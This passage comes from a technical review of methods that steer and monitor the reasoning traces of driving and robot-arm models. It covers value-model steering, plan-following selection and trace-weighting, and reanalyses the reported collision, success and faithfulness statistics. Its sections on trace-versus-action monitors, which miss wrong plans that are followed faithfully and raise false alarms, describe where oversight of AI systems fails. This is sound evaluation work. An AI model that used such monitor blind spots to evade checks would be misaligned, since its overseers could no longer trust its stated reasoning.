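Here p(w) is the policy's own probability for token w, g(w) is the value model's log-odds that the trace is correct if w comes next, and ḡ is the average of g over the ten candidates. The strength β is 15 for driving and 10 for the arm.

Suppose the next word is either "accelerate", with a probability of 70%, or "decelerate", with 30%. The value model gives the trace a 50% chance of being correct after "accelerate" and 60% after "decelerate", which are log-odds of 0 and about 0.4. With β = 15, the probability of "decelerate" rises from 30% to over 99%. So a modest difference between the value model's estimates practically decides the next word, even if that difference is an error.

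On 730 held-out driving traces, TRUST flagged 86.4% of the incorrect ones and 10.3% of the correct ones. About a quarter of its flags were false alarms. Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, correcting 76.1% of the incorrect traces but making 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect.

Best-of-4, a simpler method, takes about as long. The policy finishes four traces, and the method keeps the one the value model rates highest. It reached 85.9%. It spoiled 1.4% of the correct traces but repaired only 46.0% of the incorrect ones, since it can't help when all four traces are wrong.

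### Alpamayo 1.5: better traces and different driving

The researchers then had Alpamayo 1.5 drive through 888 simulated clips. They classed 300 clips as hard because the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. The table gives collision counts calculated from the published percentages. The results for the other 588 clips come from subtracting the hard-clip results from the totals.

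| | Unsteered | Best-of-4 | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 46 (15.33%) | 46 (15.33%) | 32 (10.67%) |
| Collisions, other 588 clips | 98 | 99 | 104 |
| Collisions, all clips | 144 | 145 | 136 |
| Largest distance from the recorded path, hard clips | 67.3 m | 61.7 m | 59.6 m |
| Same, other clips | 8.0 m | 9.3 m | 9.5 m |
| Same, all clips | 28.0 m | 27.0 m | 26.4 m |

The paper's headline result is a 30.4% drop in collisions on the hard clips. But clips counted as hard because the unsteered model did badly on them, and some of those bad runs were probably due to chance. Even an unchanged model would tend to do better on these clips the second time and worse on the others. The distances show this pattern for both methods. The figures for all clips don't have this bias. They show that TRUST reduced the largest distance by 5.9%, which is statistically significant, but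 the drop from 144 to 136 collisions could easily be due to chance.

Comparing TRUST with Best-of-4 on the hard clips is also fair, because neither method's results were used to select them. The 32 collisions against 46 suggest a real benefit in these scenes. A second run of the unsteered model would show how much luck contributed.

Since only the trace was changed, any systematic change in the driving must have come through the trace. The driving also changed in the intended direction. On the hard clips, TRUST raised the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066. The total slowdown after such statements roughly tripled, and the slowdown per statement grew by about a quarter. The car's average excess over the recorded driver's speed fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second.

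This leaves open whether the car crashed less because its reasoning was right or because it drove more slowly. Inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments would help distinguish these explanations.

### DeepThinkVLA: better traces and the same success rate

For the robot arm, the judge scored four types of claim separately. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

| Claim | Unsteered | Best-of-32 | TRUST |
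|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper holds something | 69.3 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| What to do next | 68.8 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Where things are | 82.2 | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| Which object is which | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |

In one scene, for instance, the unsteered trace included a step to open a drawer that was already open. The steered trace reflected that the drawer was open and moved on to placing the bowl inside.

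Over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, however, the success rate was 78.86% without steering and 78.26% with it. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. If we treat these changes as independent, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −2 to +1 percentage points, so a benefit of any practical size is unlikely.

The null result is fairly easy to explain because TRUST mainly corrected claims about the grasp and the next action. Inverting such claims directly changed some gripper commands, but the researchers detected no effect on the success rate or on how far the gripper advanced towards the object. The object names, which do seem to matter, were already 94.4% correct, and TRUST did not improve them. Yin and colleagues also meant the trace to make ambiguous instructions specific, but the instructions here were already clear. Trinh and colleagues recovered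 their 47.8 points in runs with a wrong instruction. A monitor that checks the target object might therefore help this model when the instruction does not specify the target.

### How often does the gripper do what the trace states?

Karnik and colleagues also counted how often stated intentions were followed by gripper movement. In their episodes, 81% of DeepThinkVLA's traces contained an intent to grasp or release. For each of these traces, they compared the gripper's width before the trace with its width during the next ten steps, ignoring changes of up to 2 mm.

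| | Unsteered | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper moved as stated | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Gripper moved the opposite way | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| No detectable movement | 76.1% | 75.6% |

Much of the 76.1% may come from traces that state an intent before the robot should act on it. For example, a trace can read "pick up the cream cheese" while the arm is still 20 cm away. The gripper should then stay as it is for the next ten steps, but this still counts as no movement.

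A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a robot picks up one object and puts it down within 120 steps, or 12 chunks. The gripper closes once and opens once, and each movement spans one or two chunks. If every trace stated the next grasp or release, a robot that followed its traces perfectly would still show no gripper movement in 8 to 10 of the 12 chunks, or 67% to 83%. The measured figure is in the middle of this range, so it is not evidence that the trace has no effect on the arm's actions.

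Without steering, fewer than four in ten of the movements that did occur went in the stated direction. Release intents did worst, with 8.7% followed and 23.7% contradicted. Some of these contradictions may also be due to timing, for example if a trace mentions both picking up an object and releasing it later. But the measure for a contradiction is strict. For a release intent, the paper uses the gripper's widest opening during the chunk, so a gripper that closes halfway through can count as unmoved.

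Under TRUST, the share of movements in the stated direction rose to 57%. The total amount of movement and the success rate stayed about the same, which suggests that the text became a better description of what the arm was doing anyway.

Such counts can be misleading. In driving, Nguyen and colleagues compared the stated intent with the commanded speed as a car approached a stopped car in its lane. Between 10 and 20 metres away, the two agreed in 92% of cases for ORION and 13% for Alpamayo 1.5, although Alpamayo 1.5 is the model whose driving follows the meaning of its trace. Its agreement is low because it slows down early, and the model still outputs an intent to brake when the car is already crawling.

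A fairer count for the gripper would compare the direction of its next movement, however late that comes, with the latest stated intent. This would still measure only agreement. To measure whether the intent influences the gripper, the researchers would have to change the intent just before a grasp is due.

### Keeping the plan and choosing the movement

*Do What You Say* makes the opposite repair. It takes the written plan as given and looks for a movement that carries it out. The model is a version of π0 that alternates between writing a plan and acting. Each plan lists all the steps, the steps already done and the step to do now. The method then works as follows:

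1. The model generates ten different action sequences for the current step. Each continues until the model is ready to write a new plan.
2. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences and show where each one leads.
3. GPT-4o compares pictures of the outcome with the current step and answers whether the robot has completed it.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

If the current step is "pick up the soup" and three sequences end with the cream cheese in the gripper, GPT-4o should reject those three.

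The table gives success rates in percent for models trained on the largest data set, averaged from the paper's results for each task. (Two of these averages differ by a point or two from the ones it prints.)

| Test | No plan | Plan | Plan and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 91 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects in the scene | 84 | 91 | 98 |
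| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 46 |
| New combinations of learned skills | 16 | 38 | 53 |

With 500 or more runs per cell, these gains are well beyond sampling error. But the simulator predicts its own future perfectly, so the robot in effect gets ten attempts at every step and keeps one that worked. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings, and prediction errors would reduce the gain. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the plan, which would require a comparison in which GPT-4o chooses among the same ten outcomes using only the original instruction.

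The paper argues that most failures come from execution. Its main evidence is that the model trained on the ten familiar tasks always wrote a correct plan for them, so its failures there came from the movements. The gains from selection also support this, since selection repairs failures without correcting the plan. For the new combinations, selection recovered 15 of the 62 points the model was missing. The other 47 could be due to wrong plans, a lack of usable sequences or mistakes by GPT-4o.

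Two of those tasks involve putting milk in the basket, one with tomato sauce and the other with butter. The model with selection succeeded in 4% of runs on each, while the model without any plan succeeded in 14% and 24%. The planning model evidently has a problem with the milk that ten attempts don't fix. The finding about execution also doesn't hold for every model, since text plans in VLA-OS scored slightly lower than their execution.

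### When the plan itself is wrong

Suppose the task calls for butter but the current step is "pick up the milk". Some of the ten sequences might reach for the butter anyway, because the image and the instruction also influence the action head. GPT-4o would reject these and approve a sequence that picks up the milk. The method therefore makes the robot follow its plan more reliably, even when the plan is wrong.

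Any model that follows its trace closely has the same problem, as the collisions after false "road is clear" traces showed. Following the trace less closely would protect the car from false traces, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the trace would then no longer reliably explain the driving.

A monitor that only compares the trace with the trajectory can't detect a wrong plan that the car follows faithfully. Yu and colleagues tested such monitors on the 100 Alpamayo 1.5 traces that people had found reliable. Nine of the corresponding trajectories were unsafe, and seven of these contradicted their trace. The best monitor caught all seven, but it also raised an alarm for 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, five matched their trace. These tests were also easier than monitoring on the road because people had already removed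 the unreliable traces, which a car would have to do itself.

One remedy is to check the plan before the robot moves. *Verify2Act* (2026) uses a learned model of the scene to predict whether each step of a robot's plan will work. In tests with a real arm handling blocks, the share of correct plans rose from 93.3% to 100%. Overall task success was 83.3%, and the remaining failures came from execution rather than planning. However, the tasks left little room for improvement in planning, and the paper describes its number of real trials as modest.

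Another remedy is to limit the trace's influence. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, compute the direction of each flow-matching step twice, with the trace (v₁) and without it (v₀), and combine the results:

v = v₀ + w (v₁ − v₀)

The model behaves normally when w = 1. Lower values weaken the trace's effect, and w = 0 removes it. A small controller chooses w at every step. It learns from simulated scenes in which the researchers try each value of w and score the finished path against the recorded drive.

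| Influence of the trace on Alpamayo 1.5 | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
| Normal (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

Each scene was run once per setting. If the runs were independent, the gap between 262 and 252 would have a standard error of about nine scenes, so it is weak evidence of an improvement in closed-loop driving. The open-loop results are clearer evidence that following every trace fully increases error. On 358 held-out scenes, halving the traces' influence reduced the error by 10.3%, and using the controller reduced the error by 16.5%. This method doesn't need to identify which statement is wrong, but it leaves the text unchanged, so an operator may read a confident reason for a lane change when the car has largely disregarded that reason.

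### Delay, judges and unfamiliar text

All of these checks take time, and a moving machine has little to spare.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| TRUST on Alpamayo 1.5 | 2.3 s per decision, 81% more than without it |
| TRUST on DeepThinkVLA | 4.4 s per chunk of ten steps |
| *Do What You Say*, ten sequences | 0.35 s per step on average |
| Monitor of Yu and colleagues, judged by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s per plan |
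| The same monitor, judged by Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s per plan |

For Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST adds a delay of about one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The paper doesn't state whether the simulated car kept moving during the delay, so the collision figures may not account for it.

*Do What You Say* averages the 7 to 10 seconds taken by a single GPT-4o query over all the steps of a sequence, but a real robot would have to pause for the query before each new part of the task. That pause may be acceptable for putting soup in a basket, but not for catching a falling cup.

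Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text, which makes it fast enough to keep up with a planner that produces ten plans per second. However, it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. Requiring two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. In a test with a different judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of contradictions caught from 88% to 60%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the system does when an alarm is raised, since an unnecessary log entry does little harm but unnecessary emergency braking can cause an accident.

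The results also depend on who judges whether a trace is correct. TRUST's value model learns from an AI judge's marks, so it can learn the judge's mistakes, as can the Pinocchio critic. When Karnik and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 100 driving scenes, steering still raised correctness from 67.8% to 79.5%, but the monitor caught only 71.2% of the traces this judge marked incorrect.

The driving judge gets camera images from only a single instant, so it often can't tell whether another car is merging or has just pulled out. It marks such traces as unclear, and they are left out of both training and scoring. The monitor's 88.9% accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well it judges claims that depend on motion, which include some of the most urgent ones in traffic. When GPT-4o judges robot arms, it sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object, and it does worse when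 something blocks the view.

A monitor may also have to evaluate text unlike its training data. TRUST's value model was trained only on unsteered traces, but steering pushes the policy towards sentences it would rarely write otherwise. The value model may overrate some of these sentences, and a large β will then make the policy more likely to write them. Karnik and colleagues suggest collecting steered traces and retraining the value model.

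The training set also underrepresents some mistakes because it includes only scenes where the six traces disagree. If all six describe the same nonexistent pedestrian and don't conflict on anything else, the scene is left out. The value model is therefore trained least on mistakes that the policy makes every time. Adding a random sample of scenes, whether or not their traces disagree, would provide some examples of these mistakes and show how often the value model misses them.
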